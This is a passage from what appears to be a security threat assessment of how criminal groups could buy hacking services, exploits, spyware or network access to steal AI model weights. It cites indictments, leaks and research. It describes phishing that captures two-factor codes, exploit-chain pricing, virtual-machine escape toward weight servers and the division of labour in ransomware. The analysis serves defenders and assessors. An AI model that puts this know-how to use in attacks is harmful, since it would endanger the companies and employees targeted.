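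Ten of the services never replied, nine turned the work down and three were scams. Only five attacked anything. The researchers gave these five a total of eleven jobs, and the paper's tables record nine attacks and five successes. In one of those successes, the service delivered a password but never got past the text-message code, so only four jobs gave access to the mailbox.

The successful jobs cost between $100 and $460 each. Advertised prices were unreliable. One service advertised $123, asked for as much as $690 and accepted $383. Prices rose like this partly because some accounts were protected by a text-message code.

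Four of the five services used phishing messages to lure the victim to a fake login page. They posed as Google, a bank, a government body, a stranger or the victim's associate. The attackers sent about ten messages on average, over one to 25 days. Most of the fake pages asked for the password and then for the two-factor code. After logging in, the intruders deleted Google's security alerts and usually downloaded the mailbox with Google's own export tool. The fifth service sent malware, which did nothing when the researchers ran it.

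These results overstate the services' success, because the researchers clicked on the links, typed in passwords and in some cases supplied the codes. Google's records of attacks on real people are more informative. Three of the services used the same automated login process, so Google could trace their attempts on 372 accounts over seven months in 2018. The attackers produced a valid text-message code for only 34 per cent of accounts. Even this figure leaves out everyone who ignored the phishing message, because Google could see only victims who had already entered a password on the fake page.

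The services in the experiment could also have attacked the victims' web servers or used an associate's account as a stepping stone, but none of them tried either. They sold one technique against one kind of target. RAND's experts thought even amateurs could feasibly use social engineering, so a gang that hires such a service saves itself some work but does not move up RAND's scale.

States have hired hackers from this tier too. According to a 2017 US indictment, officers of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) paid Karim Baratov, a freelance hacker in Canada, about $100 for each account he broke into. Baratov's lawyers said he did not know who his customers were, so buyers seem able to stay anonymous in this tier as well.

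In a 2021 report, Trend Micro linked Void Balaur, a Russian-speaking group, to attacks on more than 3,500 email addresses, including those of journalists, politicians and human rights activists. Besides phishing, the group advertised people's telephone records, passport details and flight information. For a higher price, it offered copies of some Russian mailboxes without needing to trick the owner, which might mean it had help from inside the email providers.

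Google's *Countering hack-for-hire groups* describes what appears to be Void Balaur, which had a public website and mostly attacked webmail accounts. The attackers usually kept access to a mailbox by connecting an ordinary email program to it, and they lost that access when the owner changed the password. The personal records Void Balaur sells could help a thief find and pressure an AI company's employees, but would not get the thief into the company's servers.

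### Firms that serve litigants and companies

Most of the well-documented firms are Indian and have links to one company, Appin. Reuters' *How An Indian Startup Hacked The World* (2023) traces Appin's growth from an educational startup run by the brothers Rajat and Anuj Khare into a hacking business. Appin let customers order jobs through an online dashboard, and it boasted in a 2010 presentation of hacking businessmen for corporate clients. Rajat Khare's lawyer has denied any wrongdoing. Reuters reported in its 2022 investigation that several training companies still used the Appin name and that nothing suggested they were involved in hacking.

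Former Appin employees set up their own firms as the company came under suspicion. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Inside the global hack-for-hire industry* (2022), this made the Indian industry more diverse, with BellTroX as its key new player. BellTroX belonged to Sumit Gupta, the hacker from the ViSalus case. Closing one company does not remove the skills it taught, because its former employees can use them at new firms.

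A criminal group could easily afford their prices. A former BellTroX executive told Reuters that Gupta could charge from a few thousand dollars per account up to $20,000 for "priority" targets. A German detective said he paid Appin about $3,000 to get into a blackmailer's email account and had the messages within three days. Former employees compared BellTroX's office to a cheap call centre, and some staff earned as little as $370 a month. The work was repetitive, and the staff were much less skilled than the specialists a state can assemble.

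Even so, the scale was large. Two email providers gave Reuters records of more than 80,000 messages that Indian hackers had sent to 13,000 targets between 2013 and 2020. Reuters found 35 legal cases in which the hackers had tried to steal documents from one side or the other, and found that they had targeted about 1,000 lawyers at 108 firms. The records do not identify the clients and do not always show which attempts worked, so they are better evidence of demand than of skill.

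Citizen Lab reached similar findings by studying the mistakes of a group it calls Dark Basin, which it links to BellTroX "with high confidence". The group disguised its phishing links with shortened web addresses that ran in sequence, so researchers could list nearly 28,000 of them. It also left the code and logs of its fake login pages open on the internet, and staff used their own CVs as test documents.

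Dark Basin made up for this carelessness with persistence, sending some valuable targets more than a hundred phishing messages. Citizen Lab concluded that it got into some accounts. Many messages imitated the target's colleagues and were tailored so closely to private disputes that Citizen Lab thought the clients had probably supplied detailed instructions. A client with inside knowledge of an AI company could improve a hired hacker's chances in the same way.

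Aviram Azari, an Israeli private detective, was one of Dark Basin's customers. Deibert's *Jail Time for Private Detective* reports that a US court sentenced him to 80 months in prison. According to prosecutors, Azari's clients paid him more than $4.8 million over nearly five years. That is about $1 million a year, which matches RAND's budget for a single OC3 operation. The money paid for phishing campaigns against email accounts.

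A firm can also pass on capabilities it has bought elsewhere. SecurityWeek reported that the security company SentinelOne found that Appin acquired malware through a freelancing website and used several private spyware and exploit services. A client who couldn't buy an exploit directly might therefore benefit from one by hiring a hacking firm.

Legal pressure on these firms has been slow. In a letter published in September by the Office of Senator Wyden (2026), three members of Congress asked the US Commerce Department to cut off BellTroX, CyberRoot (another Indian firm) and Appin's successor company from American software and cloud services. They complained that the hackers "continue to operate with impunity". 93.5 The Lloyd, an American radio station, reported that Appin's successor and CyberRoot did not respond to requests for comment and that reporters could not reach BellTroX.

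### Contractors to states

The firms above sometimes worked for governments, but other companies depend on government clients. The fullest account of such a company comes from the internal files of i-Soon, a Shanghai contractor. In February 2024 someone published several hundred of them, including chats, contracts and product descriptions. One local government in China had paid i-Soon less than $15,000 for access to a private website of Vietnam's traffic police. i-Soon sold data from Vietnam's economy ministry for about $55,000.

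In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers. Prosecutors say the company worked for at least 43 offices of China's security and police ministries and billed them $10,000 to $75,000 for each mailbox it broke into. It sometimes hacked a target on its own initiative and then looked for an agency to buy the data.

A criminal group could afford i-Soon's prices. An OC3 budget of $1 million would cover 13 mailboxes even at the top rate. But prices for outsiders would probably be much higher. The agencies bought repeatedly, so i-Soon could spread the cost of its tools over many jobs. A contractor that serves its own government also has little to fear from the local police, and a secret sale to a terrorist organisation would risk that protection and the rest of the company's income.

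In 2025, leaks from the Chinese security companies VenusTech and Knownsec added to the evidence that commercial firms support state hacking. Neither leak is known to document sales to criminals or terrorists, and the i-Soon files and indictment do not document any either.

Hackers with state connections have committed crimes for their own profit. In 2020 US prosecutors charged members of a group known as APT41, three of whom worked for Chengdu 404, a Chinese security company. They allegedly broke into more than 100 companies and organisations, stole virtual currency from video game companies and used ransomware. One of them allegedly told an associate that his ties to China's security ministry would protect him.

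The 2017 indictment that named Baratov describes a similar mixture in Russia. FSB officers allegedly used Alexsey Belan, a hacker already wanted in the United States, to break into Yahoo. The theft affected at least 500 million accounts. Belan reached Yahoo's internal tools for managing user accounts, then allegedly searched users' messages for gift cards and payment details to enrich himself.

In a more recent case that is still pending, Denis Obrezko, a former FSB employee, has pleaded not guilty in Boston to hacking nearly a dozen US companies and government agencies. According to RFE/RL's *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand*, the private company he worked for at the time of the alleged attacks was reportedly linked to another former FSB officer. That would fit the pattern of state-trained staff moving into private firms, but it does not show that the company took private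 clients.

Western intelligence staff have also sold their skills. Project Raven, a United Arab Emirates surveillance programme that American contractors helped build, recruited more than a dozen former US intelligence personnel, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers press Commerce to restrict Americans from aiding foreign spy agencies* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Americans Fined After Hacking for Foreign Government* describes three managers at an Emirati company who helped create tools that could take over a device without any action by its user. In 2021 they agreed to pay $1,685,000 in penalties to settle the US case against them.

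People with state-grade skills will therefore work for a new employer if the pay is good enough. At a hypothetical salary of $300,000 each, ten of them would cost $3 million a year, which is more than an OC3 budget but well within an OC4 one. But the Emirati programme could offer its recruits a government's legal cover, and many could tell themselves they were doing ordinary intelligence work. A gang would have to either find people willing to commit an obvious crime or deceive its recruits about who the client was.

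### Drug traffickers who hired hackers

Organised criminals have used hackers for work beyond email. From about 2011, drug traffickers who hid cocaine and heroin in shipping containers had hackers break into companies at the port of Antwerp. The hackers found the containers' locations and the codes needed to collect them, so the traffickers' drivers could take them before the owners arrived.

The hackers first emailed malware to the companies' staff. When the companies discovered the intrusion and blocked it, the gang broke into their offices and attached devices that recorded what employees typed. Two technicians who worked for the traffickers later said the gang had threatened them. So a criminal group may coerce skilled people into helping when money is not enough, an option that market prices don't reflect.

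In a later case, Dutch courts convicted a hacker who got into the systems of an Antwerp port company around 2020 after an employee plugged in a USB stick carrying his malware. In both Antwerp operations, hackers got into company networks and found specific information, so these operations resemble weight theft more than any email account hack does. But both also needed physical access, and the stolen codes were tiny compared with the weights of a leading model.

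The Sinaloa cartel hired a hacker to watch people, according to a June 2025 audit by the US Justice Department's inspector general. The FBI learned of the case in 2018. The hacker offered the cartel a menu of services for exploiting phones and other devices. He watched people going in and out of the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI official. He used the official's phone number to obtain call and location records, and he used the city's cameras to follow the official and see who the official met. According to the FBI, the cartel used this information to intimidate and sometimes kill potential informants.

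RAND associates intercepting communications infrastructure with OC4 attackers, and this cartel obtained a small part of that capability by hiring one person. The public account leaves out how he got the phone records. He may have hacked a telephone company, bribed someone or bought the data from a service like Void Balaur's. Similar work could help a group find an AI company's engineers and learn their routines, which would be more useful for bribing or coercing them than for attacking the servers directly.

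### From mailboxes to weights

An assessor should judge a hack-for-hire offer by what the seller has stolen before, what kind of target it came from and how the seller got in. A promise to hack any company is weak evidence of skill if the seller is known only for copying people's webmail. The price is also weak evidence, since the services in the 2019 experiment changed their prices during the job and a $20,000 fee at BellTroX could reflect the client's wealth or the target's importance.

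A mailbox is unusually easy to steal. Deceiving one person can give an intruder full access, and the email provider may supply a tool for downloading everything. Neither should be true of a well-guarded model's weights.

Phishing is also easier to block at a company than among the general public. Mirian and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, small devices that check a website's address before approving a login. An attacker with a fake page then gets nothing usable. The keys do not stop attacks that bypass the login. In the 2024 break-in at the Dutch police that RFE/RL describes, the intruder used a stolen cookie, a small file that keeps a user logged in.

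An employee's mailbox could still be a useful first step, because it might contain network diagrams, the names of people with access to the weights, or messages an attacker could copy to deceive a colleague. But going further into the network takes different skills. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts* (2020) found that in 78 per cent of hijacked company accounts, the attackers used only email applications, though they could have opened other data. A long list of hijacked mailboxes is therefore little evidence of skill inside a network, although these attackers may have been able to do more but wanted only email.

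Freelancers and firms like BellTroX add little to what RAND already expects of an OC3 attacker. Contractors such as i-Soon would add more, because their staff have stolen data from governments and companies, but the public record does not show them selling to criminals or terrorists. Individuals with the same training are a greater worry. Belan and the APT41 hackers broke into large companies and used their access for personal gain, and a rich gang could offer such people a share in a much more valuable theft. A developer that plans only against criminals should test its defences against a few equally skilled hackers, even if it doubts that any state contractor would work for a gang.

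## Exploits and commercial spyware

Even skilled hackers may be unable to break into an up-to-date browser, server or phone, but two kinds of company sell the means to do it. An exploit broker buys exploits from the people who find or steal them, then resells them. A spyware vendor builds exploits into a finished product that takes over a phone or computer and sends its contents to the customer. Spyware vendors and the best-known brokers officially sell to governments, so a gang or terrorist organisation would have to get around that rule or wait for a tool to leak.

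### What an exploit is worth

An exploit's price depends mainly on its target and on how much access it gives the attacker. Browsers run web pages in a sandbox, a restricted area that keeps hostile code away from the rest of the computer. An attacker therefore needs one exploit to run code inside the page, another to escape the sandbox, and often a third to control the operating system. Pwn2Own, a hacking contest run by Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, based its 2026 prizes for Google's Chrome browser on the access gained, offering $75,000 for the first step alone, $125,000 if the contestant also took control of the core of Windows, and $175,000 for a sandbox escape.

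Buyers also pay for reliability. If three exploits each work 90 per cent of the time, a chain of all three works about 73 per cent of the time. A failed attempt can crash a program and leave traces, which matters a lot to a buyer who may get only one chance at a well-guarded company.

Ellis (2026) argues in *What Is a Bug Worth?* that a flaw is worth only what a buyer expects to gain from using it. Governments pay the most, Ellis writes, but they want exclusivity, maintenance and limits on where else the seller can trade. Exploits need maintenance because a routine software update can break them, even if the software's maker never noticed the flaw. Ellis draws here on Mark Dowd, a veteran exploit developer, who regards an exploit that its owner can't maintain as an asset that loses value over time.

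Brokers have a financial reason to keep an exploit exclusive and turn away even a gang with plenty of cash. Every use of an exploit risks exposing it, and criminals often attack many victims at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a broker earns $100,000 a month by leasing an exploit to governments, and that there is a 10 per cent chance each month that someone discovers it and the product's maker fixes the flaw. The exploit then lasts ten months on average and earns $1 million. If a sale to a gang raised the monthly risk to 50 per cent, the exploit would last two months on average and earn $200,000. The gang would have to pay at least $800,000 to cover the loss, and more to make up for the legal risk. Once the maker has fixed the flaw, most of the government income is gone anyway, so selling to a gang costs the broker very little.

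### Published prices by target

Contest prizes are the most reliable published figures because they are money actually paid for attacks shown to work. Trend Micro reports that researchers at the 2026 contest won $1,298,250 for 47 zero-days, an average of about $27,600 per zero-day. The contest had new categories for AI databases, coding agents, software that runs models locally, and Nvidia products, so researchers are now also looking for flaws in the software around AI models. But prizes probably understate what an attacker would pay, because the organisers report each flaw to the maker for repair and the winners also gain a reputation.

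Brokers' offers can be far higher. Security Affairs reported that the broker Crowdfense was offering $10,000 to $9 million per submission in a $30 million programme that had expanded to include enterprise software. According to TechCrunch, Crowdfense's 2024 price list offered up to $3 million for a Chrome exploit, six times RAND's estimate, although the two figures may not cover the same number of steps.

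Criminals' advertisements are the weakest evidence, because outsiders can't tell whether the advertised exploits work or whether anyone bought them. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks brokers' offers and forum advertisements below leaked invoices and government disclosures as evidence of prices. The security company Positive Technologies collects such advertisements, including those for server and website exploits in its *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026).

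| Target | Price | Kind of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome or Edge browser, with escape from the sandbox | $175,000 | Contest prize (offered for Chrome, paid for Edge) | Zero Day Initiative; Trend Micro |
| Microsoft SharePoint, a document server | $100,000 | Contest prize paid | Trend Micro |
| Microsoft Exchange, an email server | $200,000 | Contest prize paid | Trend Micro |
| Microsoft Exchange | $200,000 | Criminal's asking price | Positive Technologies |
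| WordPress, website software | $105,000 | Criminal's asking price | Positive Technologies |
| FortiOS, which runs Fortinet's firewalls | $30,000 | Criminal's asking price | *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* |
| Android phone | $2.5 million | Broker's offer (Zerodium) | *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* |
| Phone, highest offer | $20 million | Broker's offer (Operation Zero) | *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* |

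Model weights sit on servers, so a thief is more likely to need a browser exploit to get onto an employee's computer, or an exploit for an internet-facing server, than one of the phone exploits that draw multi-million-dollar offers. At these prices, a gang with an OC3 budget could afford any one of the server exploits, if somebody would sell it a working one. Five at the Exchange price would use up the $1 million budget, leaving nothing to pay the people using them.

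Virtualisation software divides a physical server into isolated virtual machines, so that a cloud company can put different customers on the same hardware. An exploit that breaks this isolation could let an attacker move from a poorly guarded virtual machine to one that holds weights, if both run on the same server. At the 2026 contest, a researcher from STARLabs SG used such an exploit against VMware's ESXi to run code across the boundary between customers. In 2019 Zerodium offered up to $500,000 for exploits against ESXi or Microsoft's equivalent. A developer can avoid much of this risk by keeping its weights on servers it doesn't share.

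### Who brokers say they sell to

Zerodium, for years the best-known exploit broker, described its customers as government institutions, mainly in Europe and North America. Operation Zero, a broker in St Petersburg, has said it would sell only to customers from countries outside NATO, but that wording doesn't limit its customers to governments.

A broker's published price list shows what it might pay researchers, but not what it would charge customers or which customers it would accept. The advertised prices are usually maximums, and a broker can announce a very high one for publicity without ever paying it. So a gang with $3 million can't conclude from Crowdfense's offer for Chrome exploits that it could buy one.

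A broker's promise to vet its customers is hard for outsiders to check. Aum Shinrikyo bought chemicals through front companies, and a gang could use one to approach a careless broker. Ransomware groups do obtain zero-days. VulnCheck (2026) traces 56.4 per cent of flaws newly linked to ransomware to zero-day exploits, but that figure does not show who found or sold them.

### Peter Williams and Operation Zero

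In the best-documented leak from a Western exploit maker, Peter Williams stole eight exploit components from Trenchant between 2022 and 2025 and sold them to Operation Zero. Williams, an Australian, was a manager at Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris, according to CyberScoop. Trenchant makes hacking tools for the US government and selected allies.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Williams signed several written contracts with the broker and sent it the components over encrypted channels. Under the contracts, the broker would pay him at the sale and then periodically for support. This fits Dowd's point about maintenance, since even a broker buying stolen goods wanted the seller to stay available afterwards.

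Officials give different figures for what Williams earned. The Justice Department quotes a prosecutor who put the sales at "up to $4 million" in cryptocurrency. The U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) gives $1.3 million in payments, and the court ordered Williams to forfeit the same amount. Most likely, the contracts promised about $4 million and the broker had paid $1.3 million of it. Williams admitted that his employer lost $35 million. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

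Operation Zero paid $1.3 million for eight components, or about $160,000 each. The broker had advertised $20 million for a phone exploit. The prices aren't directly comparable, because a component may cover only one step of an exploit chain, but a thief can accept far less than a tool cost to develop. A gang that bought from such a thief might get state-grade tools well within an OC3 budget. However, it would first have to find a thief like Williams, who chose to sell to a broker that openly offered to buy.

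On the day of the sentence, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network* (2026) announced sanctions on Operation Zero and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk. According to the Treasury, Operation Zero sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user". The tools were meant only for the US government and selected allies, so this could describe a Russian intelligence agency as well as a criminal. The Treasury doesn't identify the buyer. It adds that Operation Zero's customers "could" use its tools for ransomware, but gives no case in which one did.

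The sanctions do establish a personal link to organised crime through Oleg Kucherov, whom the Treasury calls a suspected member of Trickbot, a gang whose malware has been used in ransomware attacks on US government bodies and hospitals. OFAC (2026), the Treasury office that runs the sanctions, listed him for materially assisting Zelenyuk or supplying him with goods or services. The official case is therefore that Kucherov helped the broker, not that Trickbot bought exploits from it. Still, a gang with a member who has worked with an exploit broker has a contact that most criminals lack, and the broker would know whom it was dealing with.

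According to the Treasury, Operation Zero also sought to develop ways of extracting personal and other sensitive data that people upload to applications such as large language models. This would be theft of users' data rather than model weights, but it shows that at least one broker has considered AI services as a target.

Sanctions freeze the broker's assets within American reach and bar Americans from doing business with it, but they don't stop customers elsewhere from paying it. Zelenyuk had already set up a company in the United Arab Emirates, and the State Department thinks he did so partly to get around sanctions on Russian banks. Azizjon Mamashoyev, another former associate, had created a second brokerage, Advance Security Solutions, with operations in the Emirates and Uzbekistan. The Treasury sanctioned both companies, but people with the right contacts can evidently start a new brokerage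 quickly.

### Coruna, from a surveillance customer to thieves

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) tracks a set of iPhone exploits across three users in one year. In February 2025, the researchers captured parts of an exploit chain that a surveillance company's customer was using. The victim only has to open a web page containing the exploits. The page checks the phone's model and software version, then loads a matching exploit for WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser. Further exploits get past the phone's other defences and install malware.

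That summer, Google found the same kit on many hacked Ukrainian websites, from local services to sellers of industrial equipment. The attackers delivered it only to selected iPhone users in one area. Google suspects that the attackers belong to a Russian espionage group, which it calls UNC6353.

By the end of the year, the kit was on a very large number of fake Chinese websites, most of them about finance, including one that imitated a cryptocurrency exchange. These sites attacked vulnerable iPhones wherever their owners were. Google attributes the sites to UNC6691, a profit-seeking group working from China. On one site, the group mistakenly published a version meant for testing, which exposed the kit's internal names. Google eventually recovered 23 exploits forming five complete chains, which together covered iPhone software released from September 2019 to December 2023.

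The criminals used the kit to deliver malware at the end of the exploit chain that searched notes and images for bank details and the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets. It also had modules for stealing from 18 wallet apps. Its log messages were in Chinese, and some comments in the code looked as if a language model had written them. Google would have expected a surveillance vendor's malware to have different functions, so the group seems to have combined somebody else's exploits with malware suited to its own purpose. The kit's developers had made this easier by documenting it thoroughly in English and building it from reusable parts.

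Google doesn't know how the kit passed from one user to the next. It thinks the case points to an active market for "second hand" zero-day exploits. That is plausible, but a dishonest employee or customer could also have leaked the kit. Google recovered the exploits from websites that were using them, so a capable group might have copied at least some of them without paying.

Google names neither the maker of Coruna nor the surveillance company. Others have claimed that the kit is American. Rocky Cole, a co-founder of the phone security company iVerify, told WIRED that Coruna cost millions of dollars to develop and resembled tools that others had publicly attributed to the US government, according to Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026). Two former L3Harris employees then told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed the kit, at least in part. They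 spoke anonymously, but both knew about the company's iPhone tools from their work there, according to the extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

Even if they are right, Pixel Envy's *L3Harris, a U.S. Military Contractor, Likely Built ‘Coruna’ iPhone Hacking Toolkit* notes that the route of the leak remains unclear. Williams may have sold Coruna to Operation Zero, which then passed it to Russia. The dates allow this, and UNC6353 would be an obvious customer, but the Justice Department and Treasury announcements don't mention Coruna. Such a sale also would not by itself explain how the kit reached its first and last known users.

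The criminals got Coruna late, whoever built it. Apple fixed the newest WebKit flaw it used on 22 January 2024, 13 months before Google first saw the kit and almost two years before the end of 2025. An iPhone with current software was safe from the kit. Coruna also stopped running if the phone was in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts many features to make attacks harder.

Old exploits were good enough for the thieves because they could put up many websites and wait for people with outdated phones. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) quotes iVerify describing the activity as the "first known mass iOS attack". But someone who wants a particular company's weights needs that company, or one of a small number of its employees, to be behind on updates.

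Coruna may remain useful to attackers even though the flaws it exploits have been patched. Google warns that several groups now have advanced techniques from the kit that they can reuse with newly found flaws. A group that learned from Coruna how to defeat the iPhone's deeper defences could skip some of the work of building its next exploit chain, but it would still have to find or buy a new way in.

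### DarkSword and earlier leaks

A second iPhone exploit chain, DarkSword, spread before Apple had fixed all the flaws it used. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes how the chain uses six flaws to attack iPhones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Google first saw it in early November 2025, when a group it calls UNC6748 used a fake Snapchat page to attack people in Saudi Arabia. Later that month, Google saw it in Turkey, in activity linked to the Turkish spyware vendor PARS Defense. Another PARS Defense customer used it in Malaysia in January 2026. UNC6353, the suspected Russian group from the Coruna case, had been using it against Ukrainians since at least December.

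Google told Apple about the flaws in late 2025, and Apple had fixed all of them by the release of iOS 26.3. The chain did not support iOS 26, which Apple had released in September 2025, before the first sighting, so it could not attack phones with the newest software even while some of the flaws remained unfixed. Google noticed the suspected Russian use only about a month after the first sighting, but these dates may be a poor guide to when each group got the chain. Google describes the users it found as surveillance vendors and suspected state-sponsored groups. It reports no profit-seeking gang among them but thinks the chain probably has other users.

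DarkSword also shows that a buyer can use a good tool badly. When UNC6748 added an exploit for newer phones, its code stopped choosing the right exploit for older ones, and it didn't account for a software version that had been out for two months. Google thinks someone may have written the update months before UNC6748 got or used it. The group also redirected visitors from Chrome to Safari, presumably because it had no exploit for Chrome. A security team guarding weights might notice such mistakes even if phone users don't.

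Criminals have occasionally obtained exploits before a fix was available. In July 2015 someone hacked the Italian spyware vendor Hacking Team and published about 400 gigabytes of its files, including an exploit for Adobe's Flash Player that worked on fully updated computers. Criminals added it to their attack kits before Adobe released a fix on 8 July, a few days after the leak. Because the exploit had leaked, they didn't need to pay for it or find a vendor willing to deal with them.

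The leak of the US National Security Agency's tools in 2017 matters more for company networks. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an exploit for a Windows file-sharing flaw that Microsoft had fixed in March. In May, the WannaCry malware used EternalBlue to spread by itself between computers that still lacked the update, disabling machines in about 150 countries. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for WannaCry, but criminals used the same exploit to spread their own malware. Companies often update internal machines more slowly than those facing the internet, so an exploit like this could help a weight thief with the second step, moving through the network.

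### Government spyware in other hands

Spyware is harder to pass on than an exploit because the vendor usually remains involved. The vendor replaces exploits as phone makers fix flaws, and it often controls the servers or licences that the product needs. A stolen copy without this support would soon stop working on updated phones. A customer who misuses a live system still receives the support, and the vendor does not know who really chose the target.

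These systems are also expensive. NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, charged European governments a standard price of about $7 million to attack 15 phones at a time, according to evidence in WhatsApp's lawsuit against the company. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* cites a leaked Hacking Team invoice to Sudan for €960,000 and a press report that Saudi Arabia paid NSO $55 million. Only a rich gang could pay NSO's price openly, and bribing an official who already has access would probably cost much less.

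Mexico is the most likely place to find this kind of diversion. Its authorities have disclosed paying NSO $61 million, and many federal and state agencies bought surveillance tools. In December 2020 the Guardian, working with other news organisations, reported that corrupt officials had helped drug cartels obtain spyware. Its main source, a senior official of the US Drug Enforcement Administration, said that police who had the technology would just sell it to the cartels. The official did not speak on the record, and the report did not identify a cartel that had operated Pegasus. No publicly known forensic examination of a victim's phone has tied a Pegasus infection to a cartel.

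The murder of Cecilio Pineda, a Mexican journalist, shows how hard it is to establish whether cartels have benefited from government spyware. Gunmen killed him in March 2017, and his number later turned up on a leaked list of phones that NSO's customers had apparently selected as possible targets. His phone disappeared from the scene, so nobody could check it for spyware. Even if it was infected, that would not show that the killers received any information from the spyware. The evidence makes it quite likely that some cartels have benefited from government spyware through corrupt officials, but it does not prove that any cartel has controlled such a system itself.

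Employees can take spyware from the vendor too. In 2018 Israeli prosecutors charged a former NSO employee with copying the company's code and trying to sell it online for $50 million in cryptocurrency. The potential buyer told NSO, which helped get the employee arrested. Williams had more success with Operation Zero because it already bought exploits and did not want to turn him in. A thief without such a contact risks being reported when he approaches strangers, and a gang trying to buy from him would have to worry about undercover police.

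If a gang got a corrupt official to infect the phone of an engineer at an AI company, it could read the engineer's messages, track their movements and perhaps find material for blackmail. It might also capture login codes. It would not get the weights, which are far too large for a phone and should not be accessible from one. If the company required hardware security keys and let only managed computers into its internal systems, the phone would mainly be a source of information about people.

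### After a flaw has a fix

In March 2026 a criminal advertised a $220,000 exploit for Windows Remote Desktop Services, which lets people use a computer remotely. TechSpot's *Hackers are selling a critical Windows zero-day exploit for $220,000* suggested that the price was aimed at states and corporate spies. But Microsoft had fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-21533, in February. If the advertisement described the exploit correctly, it was no longer a zero-day and would have worked only on computers without the update.

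The exploit was also less useful than its price implied, because it only gave an attacker full control of a computer they had already broken into. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a Windows 0day exploit* (2026) reports that another seller asked $160,000 in the same month for a Windows exploit of the same general kind that supposedly worked on fully updated machines. An exploit for a patched flaw should not cost more than one for an unpatched flaw. The first seller may have been hoping for an ignorant buyer, or the second may have been lying about what the exploit could do. The two advertisements don't show that a state-grade Windows exploit costs $220,000.

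A low price is also hard to interpret. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0day exploit LPE for Android* (2026) describes an exploit offered to a single buyer for $50,000, while brokers have historically paid $100,000 to $500,000 for comparable ones. The more obvious explanation is that the exploit didn't work as advertised, because a seller with a genuine one could apparently have earned more from a broker. But the seller may have been in a hurry or unable to deal with a broker. Technically weak groups have the most to gain from buying exploits, but they are also the least able to tell whether an exploit works.

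The release of a fix can help attackers for a while, because a skilled hacker can often compare the old software with the new, work out what the flaw was and write an exploit for it without a broker. After the 2026 contest, Broadcom, which owns VMware, published a fix for a critical flaw in ESX, as VMware's virtualisation software is now called, and credited the STARLabs researcher. From that day, anyone running the older version who had not installed the fix was easier to attack.

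Phones and browsers mostly update themselves, but a server that runs a model for customers may have to wait until its operator can move the work elsewhere and restart it. An assessor can ask a developer how many days pass between a fix's release and its installation on every system that can reach the weights, including virtualisation software and internal servers that outsiders never see. A delay of two days makes most second-hand exploits useless by the time a gang can buy them, while a delay of two months may mean the gang doesn't need a broker.

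## Network access sold by brokers and the ransomware trade

A group that can't break into a company may be able to buy access from someone who already has. Ransomware gangs do this routinely because they divide their work among specialists who sell to one another. This makes it cheap for a newcomer to start. The most successful gangs have also used zero-days. But the access for sale is mostly to whichever companies hackers happened to get into, which suits an extortionist much better than someone who wants one particular developer's weights.

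### Who does what

Initial-access brokers often start with logins stolen by an infostealer, malware that copies saved passwords from an infected computer. In *Malware Finances and Operations*, Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley (2023) found that stolen logins sold for median prices of $5 and $7 on two criminal markets. According to Cloudflare's *Black Basta's blunder*, brokers search large collections of these logins for accounts on companies' remote-access systems, then sell the access to ransomware gangs.

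Ransomware developers supply the software and run the websites where victims pay, while affiliates carry out the attacks. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) traced ransoms paid to the Conti gang and found that, where a payment was visibly split, the gang's core most often kept 20 per cent. *Black Basta Exposed* (Keller, 2025) puts the affiliates' usual share at 70 to 80 per cent.

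| Role | What they supply | How they earn | Use to a weight thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password seller | Logins copied from infected computers | A few dollars per login | Could include a login of an employee or contractor |
| Initial-access broker | A working way into a network | Often hundreds or thousands of dollars per sale | Covers the first step of the theft |
| Ransomware developer | Encrypting software, payment and leak sites | A share of each ransom | Little |
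| Affiliate | Moves through the network, copies data, runs the ransomware | Most of each ransom | High, because these skills carry over |
| Negotiator | Bargains with the victim | Salary or share | Only if the thief wants a ransom |
| Launderer | Turns cryptocurrency into usable money | Commission | Only if the thief wants money |

*Inside LockBit* (2025), an analysis of a database leaked from the LockBit gang, describes a low-tier affiliate programme with an entry price of $777. The fee gives a newcomer access to ransomware, but ransomware doesn't help anyone copy weights. A weight thief would do better to hire experienced affiliates, who know how to move through a company's network and get data out.

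### What an access listing offers

A broker's listing usually describes the victim without naming it, so that the victim can't discover the breach and fix it. According to ZeroFox, a security company, listings may give the victim's location, estimated revenue and security software, and the level of privileges for sale. A buyer who wants access to a particular AI developer may have to guess from these details which listing matches.

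Privileges determine how much the buyer can do at first. Most companies manage their Windows computers and accounts together as a domain. A domain user has an ordinary employee's account, while a domain administrator controls nearly every account and computer in it. Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) examined 530 sale threads on five criminal forums from the second half of 2025. Domain-user privileges made up 42.9 per cent of those offered, and domain-administrator privileges 32.1 per cent.

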